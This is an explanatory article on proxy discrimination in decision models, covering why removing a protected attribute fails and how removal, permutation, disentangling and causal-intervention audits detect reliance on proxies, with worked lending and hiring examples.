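# Detecting proxy discrimination in decision models by intervening on concepts

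## What is proxy discrimination, and why does deleting the protected attribute not prevent it?

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision model disadvantages a group of people by relying on stand-ins for a characteristic it should not use. The model may be a credit score, a program that ranks job applications, or a language model that a recruiter asks for a shortlist. A characteristic on which law or ethics forbids decisions to depend is called a protected attribute. For the United States, the Stanford MSE 125 course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and notes that the exact list depends on the statute. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about the protected attribute.

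In the same literature, "proxy" can also mean an outcome that developers measure in place of the one they care about. The medical review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a well-known case in which a health program used the cost of care as its measure of illness and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. The fault there was in the outcome the model predicted, whereas proxy discrimination concerns the inputs a model uses to make its predictions.

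### A lender that never sees the group

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for a loan. The lender refuses everyone in postcode 1 and approves everyone in postcode 2.

| | Postcode 1 (refused) | Postcode 2 (approved) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Group B | 100 | 400 | 80% |

The lender's file may contain a column recording each applicant's group, but the rule doesn't use it. Deleting the column would therefore change none of the 1,000 decisions, and the gap would remain 60 percentage points.

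A model can learn such a rule from past decisions. Suppose the lender's staff refused every applicant from group A and approved every applicant from group B for years, and the lender then trains a model to reproduce their decisions, with the group column deleted but the postcode kept. The staff refused 400 of 500 applicants in postcode 1 and approved 400 of 500 in postcode 2. Ordinary training minimises errors, so the model learns to refuse everyone in postcode 1 and approve everyone in postcode 2. This is the postcode rule, and it matches 80% of the old decisions.

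Human lenders discriminated by proxy long before decision models did. The best-known example in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) is redlining, in which firms refused to serve whole neighbourhoods that they rated as risky because of who lived there. In a more recent American case, the student lender Earnest Operations gave its underwriting model the average loan default rate at a borrower's college. According to *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025), this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and stop using the variable. The settlement also covered several other practices, and the allegations were not tested at trial.

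### Why the other inputs make up for the missing one

Researchers call withholding the protected attribute "fairness through unawareness", or blindness. The standard explanation of why it fails comes from Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Classification*. They note that visiting pinterest.com once had a small correlation with being female in the United States. You can infer almost nothing about a visitor from this alone, but a browsing history contains many such hints, and together they are more informative.

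Features that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal a lot. If two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in their average on a normally distributed feature, guessing a person's group from that feature alone succeeds 54% of the time. With *n* such independent features, the success rate is Φ(0.1√*n*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 84% for 100 features and 98% for 400. So if a classifier relied on the protected attribute before it was removed, the retrained classifier will tend to use a redundant encoding, the same information spread over other features. The textbook chapter concludes that the result is essentially the same classifier.

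In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names and asked language models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and gender. The résumés included up to four kinds of marker that people in Singapore associate with particular ethnic groups and genders: languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, guessed gender with an F1 score of 0.47 (1 is perfect) when only the languages were present. Adding activities raised the score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The languages alone were enough to guess ethnicity. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, so an ordinary résumé probably reveals less.

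Sometimes a model can infer a protected attribute from data in which people can't identify what reveals it, so an engineer would not know what to delete. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell a patient's race from a scan. Yet Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models that predicted self-reported race from X-rays with an AUC between 0.91 and 0.99. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of the group above a random non-member; guessing gives 0.5.) They looked for the source of this signal, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave about 0.65. Cropping, blurring and filtering the images weakened the signal without removing it.

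Even when proxies are easy to find, deleting them can remove useful information. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst as saying that criteria that reveal group membership are often also relevant to the decision, so withholding them makes decisions less accurate for everybody.

### Capacity and use

An input can reveal a protected attribute without affecting a model's predictions. Weerts and colleagues therefore base their analysis on the distinction between proxy capacity, which is how well someone could recreate the protected attribute from the proxy, and proxy use, which is how much the proxy influences the model's predictions. In the lending example, the postcode has considerable capacity because guessing "A" for postcode 1 and "B" for postcode 2 is right for 800 of the 1,000 applicants. If a second lender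 collected the same postcodes for its mailing list but made decisions on repayment history alone, the postcode would have the same capacity but zero use.

Capacity is the easier of the two to measure, because it requires only data, not access to the model. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a classifier to predict the attribute from all the other inputs and use its AUC to measure the strength of the proxies. A summary figure like this can hide how strong a proxy is for some groups of people. Weerts and colleagues examined a dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which records each person's relationship to the householder. The mutual information between that variable and sex, measured from 0 (independent) to 1 (interchangeable), was only 0.271. But the "husband" category held 19,715 men and one woman, and the "wife"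 category 2,328 women and three men, so the variable reveals the sex of nearly everyone in those two categories.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore scores a feature by its most revealing value or range. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, also argues that a fixed cut-off treats groups unequally. Suppose an auditor flags a feature only when at least 95% of the people in some range of it belong to one group. If that group makes up half the population, people in that range must be at least 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times as common, so proxies for small minorities would mostly go unflagged. Sharma fixes this ratio and lets the cut-off vary with group size. In the lending example, the ratio for postcode 1 is 4, because 80% of group A live there, compared with 20% of group B.

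A proxy can also be a combination of attributes, which makes the problem harder. Attending a certain school may reveal little about a person's sex, and so may being over a certain age, but if the school admitted only boys until some year, the two together can identify men. Weerts and colleagues call this a complex proxy.

None of these measurements shows whether a model uses the protected attribute in its decisions. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine language models 620 résumés that declared the same language and differed only in a passage about community involvement and interests. The models identified the intended ethnocultural background about 76% of the time. When asked to score the same résumés against a job description, they gave minority candidates and their Anglo counterparts almost equal marks, with any common effect below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This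 is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems, because most of the models shortlisted everyone, which left little room for a difference to appear. Tan and colleagues used more heavily marked résumés and found differences in outcome. Across 18 models, résumés with Chinese and Caucasian male markers tended to rank highest and those with Malay and Indian markers lowest. The models could infer background in both experiments, so only a test of their decisions could distinguish the two cases.

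### What writers have meant by the term

The distinction between capacity and use goes back to Tschantz (2022), whose *What is Proxy Discrimination?* surveys existing definitions. Tschantz starts with two claims that sound alike. The claim that zip code is a proxy for race in lending describes a correlation, whereas the claim that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race describes what the model does. Writers have based definitions on correlation, on use, and on intention.

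On the purely statistical view, any variable that correlates with the protected attribute is a proxy for it. Tschantz finds this definition too broad to be much help, because nearly every interesting variable correlates at least weakly with race. The correlation also depends on the population: it might be absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. And the definition includes cases that hardly anyone would call discrimination. For example, a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia isn't using it as a stand-in for race.

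Causal definitions also require the proxy to affect the output. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, 2017) defines proxy discrimination as the presence of correlates of a protected class that causally influence the system's output. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus and colleagues, 2017) considers whether setting the proxy to a different value would change the prediction. In Tschantz's reading of Datta, the auditor changes the proxy and holds every other input fixed, whereas Kilbertus and colleagues also let inputs that depend on the proxy change. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiring model that rewards years of programming experience and gives almost no weight to the applicant's degree subject. Changing only the subject barely affects the score. But computing students start programming earlier, so the score does change if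 experience changes with the subject.

Intentional definitions depend on why someone chose the proxy. Tschantz cites the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who defines proxy discrimination as selecting one group in order to reach another. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz take a middle position, that proxy discrimination occurs when a proxy is useful to a firm because of its link with the protected attribute, whether or not anyone at the firm knows it. The lender's postcode rule meets the statistical definition and both causal ones. It also meets the intentional one if a manager drew the boundary to keep group A out, but ordinarily not if a model learned the same boundary from old records.

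Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. Tschantz also warns that research which tries to detect and eliminate proxy discrimination as such must either define it artificially narrowly or forbid almost all classification. More definitions have appeared since. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025), for instance, defines a proxy in formal logic relative to a stated body of background knowledge, so there is no proxy if that knowledge does not mention the protected attribute. Tschantz's warning is a serious problem for anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict on a model. It matters less to an auditor who wants to measure how strongly a particular attribute moves a particular model's decisions, because that can be done without first settling the definition.

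The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, whose US counterpart is disparate treatment, means treating a person less favourably because of a protected attribute. EU law allows almost no justification for direct discrimination, and EU courts extend the concept to criteria inextricably linked to an attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in the United States, means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A decision-maker may justify such a rule, for example by showing that the business needs it.

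### Attributes inside the model

A neural network has no explicit rule that a person could read, as they could the postcode rule. It turns an input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and the last layer produces a decision. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer, and the numbers in it are called activations. Nobody assigns meanings to these numbers. Training gradually adjusts the layers' arithmetic until the outputs fit the training data, and intermediate quantities that help with this tend to form in the process.

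A protected attribute is often useful for prediction. If loan repayment differs on average between two groups, a network that computes something close to group membership from addresses, hobbies and turns of phrase will make fewer errors. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and the gender of the person described helps with that too. The clues to a protected attribute may be explicit or implicit. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) searched language models for units that respond to race and ethnicity, whether a text stated them ("a Black patient") or conveyed them through language, culture or geography.

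A model may encode an attribute without using it in its decisions. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's activations, to predict the gender of the name at the end of a message. The probe was right up to 72% of the time, but the name had no effect on the model's answers. The activations distinguished far more clearly between message styles associated with men and with women, and style did change the answers. Conversely, an attribute that barely affects one measured output may still affect others. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), a user's stated race or gender shifted the model's internal estimate of the user's expertise but barely changed the property of the answers that the researchers measured. In other tasks, those estimates did influence the model's output.

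### Observing and intervening

An auditor who compares approval rates between groups is observing an association. An auditor who changes something and reruns the model is intervening. Statisticians mark the difference by writing P(approval | group = A) for the approval rate among people who are in group A, and P(approval | do(group = A)) for the rate after someone has set the group to A for everybody. In the lending example the numbers come apart completely:

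- Observed, the approval rate is 80% in group B and 20% in group A, a difference of 60 points.
- If the auditor overwrites the group column, first with "B" for all 1,000 applicants and then with "A", the approval rate is 50% both times, a difference of zero.
- If the auditor overwrites the postcode in the same way, the rate goes from 100% to 0%.

The reason, according to Tschantz, is that learning one fact about a person also tells you about other facts correlated with it, whereas setting that fact by hand breaks the correlation. For example, learning that someone belongs to group A makes it likely that they live in postcode 1, but entering "A" in the group column doesn't change where they live. Experiments of this kind are usually hard to run on people. In Tschantz's example, a parole board would have to release every prisoner to learn how many reoffend. But a model is a program, so the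 auditor can easily run it again with a different input.

The example also shows that an intervention can fail to detect proxy discrimination. Overwriting the group column has no effect on a model that refuses 80% of group A, because the model does not get its information from that column. To detect reliance on proxies, the auditor has to change the attribute where the model picks it up, either in the inputs that suggest it or in the representation that the model computes from them. The auditor can think of the attribute as a concept, which is a property that people can name, such as gender or work experience, and that an input may state or only suggest.

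1. Choose a concept. This will be a protected attribute, together with some others for comparison, including ones on which the decision ought to depend.
2. Change that concept and as little else as possible, either by rewriting the input or by altering the representation while the model runs.
3. Measure how far the decisions move between the original and the changed version, for example as the share of applicants whose result flips or as the average change in score.
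4. Do the same for the other concepts and rank them all by the size of their effect. In a hiring model, gender ranking above work experience would be a warning sign even if no input column mentioned gender.

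## What do audits that remove or hide features find, and what do they miss?

A removal audit, the oldest way to learn whether a model relies on an input, deletes, hides or scrambles that input and checks whether the model's decisions change. These methods can give very different results when two inputs carry the same information.

### Deleting, redacting and shuffling

The crudest method, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, is to drop a column, retrain the model and compare the errors of the two models. Because retraining produces a new model, the comparison indicates whether a developer could do without the column but doesn't show how the deployed model uses it.

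In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick trained four types of classifier to predict high income from US census records, and the same four to predict a history of arrests from a survey of young Americans. They trained each classifier once with gender as an input and once without. In the census data, the correlation between gender and the predictions ranged from 0.213 to 0.220 with the gender column and from 0.215 to 0.218 without it. Removing the column also made little difference to the correlation for the arrest predictions. An auditor who tested only the gender column would have found that the classifiers trained without it did not use gender, although their predictions still differed between men and women about as much.

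Redacting text is the equivalent of deleting a column. The auditor blacks out a name or a pronoun and reruns the same model, usually without retraining it. This can leave other clues in place. In the Singapore experiment, language models inferred gender from the hobbies and activities on nameless résumés, and a college name can give away as much. Dialect is also a clue, and an auditor can't remove it by blacking out words. Sharma cites work by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, who found that language models assign worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone. Removing dialect means rewriting the text, and researchers have done little to check whether such rewriting preserves what the person meant.

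A third method, permutation, keeps the model and shuffles one column among the people in the dataset. Everyone gets someone else's value, so the column has the same overall distribution but no longer has any connection with the rest of the record. Datta and colleagues turned this idea into a general measure, quantitative input influence. The auditor picks a quantity of interest *Q*, such as the approval rate for women or the gap between two groups, and computes

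influence of input *i* = *Q*(original data) − *Q*(data with input *i* replaced by random draws).

One example is a moving company whose hiring model receives both gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. The model approves 20% of women. Randomising gender leaves that figure unchanged, but randomising lifting ability raises it, so the model is using lifting ability and not gender, even though both correlate with its decisions.

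The measure can also find proxies if the auditor chooses the right *Q*. In the postcode example from the previous section, *Q* can be the gap in approval rates, which is 60 points. Randomising the group column leaves the gap at 60, so that column has no influence. Randomising the postcode brings both groups to 50% approval, so the postcode accounts for the whole gap. In the census data, Datta and colleagues found that marital status had more influence than sex on the gap between men and women. In the arrests data, drug history correlated with race and strongly influenced the predictions, but randomising it widened the racial gap. The model's reliance on that input had been narrowing the gap, so an influential correlate of race doesn't necessarily harm the group.

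Testing one input at a time often finds nothing. Suppose a model approves only people who are both old and rich. For someone young and poor, changing age alone or income alone would not change the decision. For more than half of 19,537 people in the census data, no single input could change the result when randomised.

### When two proxies carry the same information

The problem is worst when one proxy duplicates another. Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone who lives in postcode 1 *or* attended school 1, and that everyone in postcode 1 went to school 1 and nobody else did. As before, 500 of the 1,000 applicants live in postcode 1, so the model refuses those 500. The table shows how many decisions change under each kind of removal, provided that the model has no other inputs, a blank entry doesn't trigger a refusal, and a retrained model learns to copy the old decisions. The figures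 for shuffling are averages.

| What the auditor does | To postcode only | To school only | To both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks the entries | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Deletes the column and retrains | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Shuffles among all applicants | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Shuffles only among applicants whose other inputs match | 0 | 0 | 500 |

If an auditor blanks either the postcode or the school, the other still triggers every refusal, so each input appears harmless even though together they determine every decision. Ordinary shuffling registers an effect, but only because it creates artificial applicants who live in postcode 1 and went to school 2. All 250 changed decisions go from approval to refusal, so an auditor who used this test to explain a refusal would conclude that neither input mattered. The same redundancy can arise inside a neural network's representation.

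Datta and colleagues deal with this by randomising sets of inputs together. They divide the joint effect among the members of a set using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for splitting a payoff among players. It averages each input's added effect over every order in which the auditor could remove the inputs. If the auditor blanks the entries for postcode and school, the first removal changes no decisions and the second changes 500, so each input gets 250. This method can take a lot of computation. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and more than a million subsets, so Datta and colleagues estimate the averages from random samples.

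Some of these methods fail together because they estimate the same quantity. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) show in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that, when squared error is the measure of accuracy, deleting a column with retraining and shuffling it among matching people both estimate the predictive value that a feature adds beyond all the others. This value is the right one for deciding which data to collect, since there is no point in paying for the same information twice, but it can miss inputs whose signal is also carried by other features.

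Suppose the outcome equals feature 1 exactly, and feature 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with feature 1 but no effect of its own. Deleting feature 1 leaves 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the variation in the outcome unexplained, while deleting feature 2 leaves none unexplained. As the correlation approaches 1, the share left unexplained by deleting feature 1 also approaches zero. Du and colleagues instead convert the inputs into independent coordinates, measure each coordinate's importance and divide it among the original inputs. For normally distributed features and a linear relationship, their method reproduces an older formula that gives feature 1 a score of 68% and feature 2 a score of 32%. If the correlation were perfect, each would get 50%.

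So the shared signal no longer disappears, but feature 2 now gets nearly a third of the credit for an outcome that doesn't depend on it. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) reports a more extreme case in random forests, which are models made of many decision trees. When some features are more correlated than others, pure noise features can rank as the most important. A score that spreads credit across correlated inputs is useful for choosing which features to investigate, but it is poor evidence that a model uses any one of them.

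### Hiding an attribute along with everything that predicts it

In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) hide an attribute by altering every other feature just enough that it can't act as a proxy and reveal the attribute. They then run the original model on the altered data. They need to see only the model's outputs, and the attribute doesn't have to be one of the model's inputs.

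For a numerical feature such as income, the procedure works percentile by percentile. If the median income is £30,000 in group A and £50,000 in group B, then the median person in each group gets £40,000, and the same happens at every other percentile. Both groups end up with the same distribution of incomes, but people keep their income rank within their group, which random shuffling would destroy. For a categorical feature, the procedure moves as few people as possible until every group has the same mix of categories.

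In the lending example with the postcode alone, 400 people from group A and 100 from group B live in postcode 1. To hide the group, the procedure moves 150 people from group A out of postcode 1 and 150 from group B into it, so that each group has 250 there. This reverses 300 of the model's 1,000 decisions, whereas overwriting the group column reversed none. The model now approves half of each group.

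Adler and colleagues first tested the method on 6,000 artificial items with three equivalent features: the row number, twice the row number and minus the row number. A decision tree learned to use only the first. They compared their method with an earlier permutation method by Andreas Henelius and colleagues, measuring the share of the tree's predictions that stayed the same. Permutation left 50% of predictions unchanged for the feature the tree used and 100% for the other two. Their own method left 50%, 53% and 53% unchanged, so it also detected the two features the tree did not use.

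On the 1994 census data, permuting (randomly scrambling) sex or race changed practically none of a decision tree's predictions. Hiding sex along with its proxies changed 13% of the predictions, and hiding race changed 8%. Hiding features therefore revealed a dependence that permutation missed, though these were still the two smallest effects among the 14 features. On data from 38,624 released prisoners, three types of model that predicted rearrest all relied most on prior arrests, age at release and time served, and sex was among the four least important features.

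The original measure of influence, loss of accuracy, worked badly on a set of 1,000 German credit records. The models were already poor, so hiding a feature could raise or lower their accuracy more or less at random. Counting how many of a model's decisions changed gave a much steadier ranking of features. This count is also more relevant to investigating discrimination, since an inaccurate model can discriminate too.

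The procedure's main technical weakness is that it alters features one at a time. Suppose each person in group A gives the same answer to two yes-or-no questions, each person in group B gives one yes and one no, and half of each group answers yes to each question. Neither answer alone helps predict a person's group, so the procedure changes nothing. But a model that checks whether the two answers match can identify the group every time.

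### Finding the proxy inside the program

The methods so far all change a model's inputs and observe its outputs. In 2017, Datta, Matt Fredrikson and others proposed looking inside the model for the step that uses a proxy. They treat the model as a program and examine its sub-expressions, such as the test "does the applicant live in postcode 1?" in a decision tree. The program has proxy use of a protected attribute if at least one sub-expression meets two conditions.

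- Its result is associated with the attribute, with a strength of at least ε. They measure strength by a form of mutual information that runs from 0 to 1.
- Its result influences the decision, to a degree of at least δ. This is the probability that the decision changes when the auditor replaces the sub-expression's result with the result for another person picked at random.

In the lender's postcode test, the influence is 0.5. The association is only 0.16 even though the postcode correctly indicates the group of 80% of applicants, so a low ε can correspond to quite a strong proxy.

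In a redlining example, a bank wants to favour mostly white zip codes without this showing in its approval rates. So it also makes offers in mostly Black zip codes, but to people who have shown little interest in a loan and will probably decline. Offers overall then have no association with race, and comparing approval rates would reveal no disparity. An auditor who can read the bank's decision program can still find the test in it that predicts race and affects decisions.

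The definition in Datta et al. depends on how a program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different verdicts. This is awkward but unavoidable, because Datta et al. prove that no definition based only on the relation between inputs and outputs can satisfy all four of the natural requirements they list. One is that a model that uses an attribute directly should get the same verdict as a model that first computes it from other inputs. Another is that adding an unused input should not change the verdict.

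In a decision tree trained on the census data without the gender column, the first test was relationship status, the same proxy for sex that Weerts and colleagues examined. On credit records for 125 people in Japan, the first test was whether the applicant had a job. Having a job was more strongly associated with gender than the final decision was (0.020 against 0.005), but a lender could well defend it as relevant to repayment. A person using the method has to judge whether that defence is sound.

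The method has severe practical limits. The auditor needs the model's code. The search covers single expressions, so it misses weak proxies that matter only when many of them combine. The method's programming language could in principle express a deep neural network, but the program would be too large to search.

### Giving the attribute its own coordinate

*Disentangling Influence* (Marx, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to change all of an attribute's proxies together, without working through them one by one. The method trains three neural networks on the audited model's input data.

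1. An encoder compresses each person's record into a short code.
2. A second network tries to guess the attribute from that code, and training penalises the encoder when the guesses are good.
3. A decoder rebuilds the full record from the code and the attribute's true value, which it receives as a separate number.

If training succeeds, the code contains no information about sex, so the decoder can get that information only from the separate number. When the auditor changes that number, everything related to sex in the data changes in the rebuilt record. The auditor then passes this record to the model under test. Marx and colleagues measure the effect with SHAP, an established method based on Shapley values, for a single person or the whole population.

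The first test used a model that adds two random numbers, *x* and *y*. The data also included 2*x*, *x*², 2*y* and *y*², which the model ignored. A direct audit found influence only for *x* and *y*. With a perfect, hand-built encoder and decoder, all the derived variables had the same influence as the originals, and unrelated noise had none. With learned networks the pattern was similar but less clean, and some noise variables appeared to have influence for some records. On the census data, the encoder-decoder audit found substantially more influence for sex than a direct audit did, and it found influences of nationality that the direct audit had missed.

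The results depend on how well the auxiliary networks work. If the code still contains information about sex, the audit will underestimate the influence of sex, and Marx and colleagues warn that this may have happened for rare categories in the census data. If the decoder rebuilds records badly, the errors may affect the tested model's predictions. Marx and colleagues saw signs of this with a classifier that recognised heart shapes in small images. The audit correctly ranked shape above position, size and orientation, but it gave shape only a small influence, although the classifier was 97% accurate.

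This audit changes an attribute inside a representation in the auditor's own networks. The result describes how the model responds when sex and its correlates change together, but doesn't establish whether the model itself computes anything resembling sex. The auditor also needs to know each person's group, as Adler and colleagues do. Lenders often have to guess race from names and addresses, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that such guesses can hide real disparities or create false ones.

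### Screening features before the model sees them

Developers often screen features for proxies before training and delete the ones that look too revealing. Sharma's test, which is meant for this screening, flags a feature if, in some range of its values, the share of people who belong to a group reaches a threshold *T*.

The threshold follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the group's share of the population, so that the odds that a random person belongs to it are π/(1−π). If people in a certain range are *B* times as common inside the group as outside it, the odds for someone in that range are *B*π/(1−π). Converting these odds to a probability gives

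*T* = *B*π / (1 − π + *B*π).

With *B* = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, but only 37% for a group that makes up 3%.

Mutual information averages over everyone, so it stays low when a value reveals group membership but few people have it. In one simulation, 1% of people had a special value of a feature. As Sharma strengthened the link between that value and the group, the group's share of those people rose from 26% to 92%, while mutual information rose only from 0.001 to 0.014. In the census data, Asian and Pacific Islander people make up 3.1% of the dataset, but 95% of those born in the Philippines and 98% of those born in China. Yet the birthplace with the highest mutual information was "United States", where they make up only 1%. This is because mutual information also reflects evidence against membership, and far more people were born in the United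 States.

Sharma proposes a feature adjuster as an alternative to deleting a flagged feature. It adds to each person's value a correction computed from their other features. Training favours small corrections that make the range of values most revealing of group membership less so. In Californian census data from 2018, having no high-school diploma was associated with the category "some other race". Deleting education lowered an income classifier's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Adjusting it preserved 51% to 89% of the benefit of keeping education, while the group's share of people in the most revealing range fell from 29% to between 14% and 24%. The settings that hid the group best also preserved the least accuracy.

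The test never runs the decision model, so it measures only capacity. The lender's postcode has a ratio of 4, so it would pass at *B* = 19 despite the 60-point gap it produces, but fail at *B* = 3, the value Sharma uses for the Californian data. Sharma leaves the choice of *B* to the organisation that applies the test, which gives a lender considerable control over the result. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the research and has patent applications pending on the methods.

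### Removal itself, or one feature at a time?

Some of these failures come from testing features one at a time, and a better search can reduce them. An auditor with unlimited computing time could test every possible set of features. The duplicated postcode and school would show their effect once the auditor blanked both. The auditor would also find sets of weak proxies and pairs of answers that reveal a group only in combination. Sharma acknowledges that features which each pass the screening test can still reveal the group jointly.

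Other failures would remain because they come from removal itself. Deleting the protected attribute's column does nothing to a model that never used it. Deleting the proxies as well does change decisions, but Adler and colleagues point out that part of the change comes from losing what a zip code indicates independently of race. The auditor can't tell how large that part is. Ceccon and colleagues have an experimental procedure that deletes the strongest predictor of the attribute, then the next strongest, and so on. When hundreds of features each reveal a little about the attribute, an auditor who continued until it was unpredictable could end up with almost no inputs. A record full of blanks or shuffled entries may also resemble no real applicant, so the model's response to it would be weak evidence of how the model treats people.

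The audits by Adler and colleagues and by Marx and colleagues avoid much of this by altering the proxies instead of deleting them. But they alter everything that correlates with the attribute. For the moving company's model, hiding gender would also change the applicants' lifting ability, so these audits would report that gender influences the model. Datta and colleagues' measure gives an influence of zero for the same model. Both results are correct, but only the first counts the effect of gender through lifting ability.

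## What does it mean to change a protected attribute, and which of its effects count as discrimination?

Audits of the same model can reach different conclusions about gender, as they did for the moving company, because they change different things. "Changing an applicant's gender" can mean changing the person, what the application reveals about the person, or what the model infers from the application.

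Suppose Maria applies for a job. Her résumé shows a woman's first name, six years of experience and membership of a women's hockey club. The employer's model computes an internal estimate *g*, from 0 to 1, of whether the applicant is female. A woman's name adds 0.6 to this estimate and a women's club adds 0.4. The model's score is 40 + 5 × (years of experience) − 10*g*. Suppose also that Maria took two years off work after having a child, and that she would have kept working if she were a man.

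| What the auditor changes | Experience | *g* | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 years | 1 | 60 | |
| Maria's gender in the world, with all its consequences | 8 years | 0 | 80 | +20 |
| The first name on the résumé | 6 years | 0.4 | 66 | +6 |
| The first name and the club | 6 years | 0 | 70 | +10 |
| The model's internal estimate | 6 years | 0 | 70 | +10 |

Nobody can measure the 20 points directly, because that would require rerunning Maria's life as a man. Half of them come from her shorter career, and the employer could argue that the model gives every applicant credit for experience. Changing only the name reveals 6 of the 10 points that the model deducts for being female, since the hockey club still indicates her gender. Changing both signals reveals all 10, and so does setting the model's internal estimate of her gender to zero. These two methods agree only because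 the club has no other effect on the score. If the model also gave points for team sports, deleting the club from the résumé would remove those points too, while changing the internal estimate would leave them in place.

### The causal concept effect

Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on input *x*, and *x*[*C*=*c*] for the version of that input in which concept *C* has the value *c*. The individual causal concept effect is the difference that the concept makes to one input:

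individual effect = *f*(*x*[*C*=1]) − *f*(*x*[*C*=0]).

The causal concept effect is the average of these differences over all inputs:

causal concept effect = E[ *f*(*x*[*C*=1]) − *f*(*x*[*C*=0]) ].

Statisticians who study medical treatments use the same two quantities, with the patient's recovery in place of the model's output. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) illustrates them with 24 invented job applicants, 12 women and 12 men. The employer hires five of each, so the observed gap is zero. The example also specifies whether each applicant would have been hired as a member of the other sex. The employer would hire 12 applicants if all 24 were women and nine if all were men, so the average effect of being a woman is +3/24, or 12.5 percentage points. Four applicants would be hired only as women, one would be hired only as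 a man, and the other 19 would get the same decision either way. An auditor who reports only the average would miss the woman who was rejected but would have been hired as a man.

An employer considers each applicant only once, but an auditor can run a model on both versions of an input. Constructing *x*[*C*=1] is difficult because the formula doesn't specify what else should change with the concept. In Maria's case, the answer could be 6, 10 or 20 points, depending on what else the auditor changes.

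### Total, direct and indirect effects

The usual way to make that decision explicit is to list the mediators, which are the variables through which the attribute may influence the outcome. For Maria, these are her experience, her name and her club. Let *Y* be the score, let *x*₀ and *x*₁ be two values of the attribute, and let *W* stand for all the mediators together. Then

- total effect = E[*Y* with *x*₁ and *W* as under *x*₁] − E[*Y* with *x*₀ and *W* as under *x*₀]
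- direct effect = E[*Y* with *x*₁ and *W* as under *x*₀] − E[*Y* with *x*₀ and *W* as under *x*₀]
- indirect effect = E[*Y* with *x*₁ and *W* as under *x*₁] − E[*Y* with *x*₁ and *W* as under *x*₀].

With these definitions, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. A path-specific effect is the part that passes through chosen mediators. With *x*₀ as female and *x*₁ as male, the total effect for Maria is 20 points, of which 10 pass through experience, 6 through the name and 4 through the club. The direct effect is zero, as it is for any model that reads only the résumé, provided the mediators include everything in the résumé that depends on gender.

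If the auditor had listed experience as the only mediator, the 10 points from the name and the club would have counted as direct. So whether an effect counts as direct depends on the auditor's diagram as much as on the model. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2023) makes this point in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* about a standard diagram of hiring, in which one arrow runs from race to the decision and another path runs through qualifications. Weinberger notes that one could just as well draw the direct arrow as a path through the name on the application.

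An observed gap can also include a part that the attribute did not cause, directly or indirectly. If the women in an applicant pool happen to be younger than the men and the model favours older applicants, the women will score lower even though gender did not cause the difference. Researchers call this part of the gap the spurious effect.

Someone then has to decide which paths are acceptable. The best-known example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of men and 34% of women got in. Within departments the rates were about the same, and the overall gap arose because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Whether the university discriminated depends partly on whether one accepts the path from gender through choice of department to admission, which statistics can't settle.

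With more variables, the analyst needs a rule for choosing which causal paths to accept. In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) describe a system for generating applicant profiles. The system accepts any path that passes through at least one variable the analyst has declared justified. If education is justified, sex may affect salary through education, or through education and then employment, but not through employment alone.

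### Two criteria with opposite presumptions

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus and colleagues propose two criteria for judging paths.

Under **unresolved discrimination**, every path from the protected attribute to the prediction counts as discriminatory unless it passes through a resolving variable, which is one that the attribute influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Choice of department could be such a variable.

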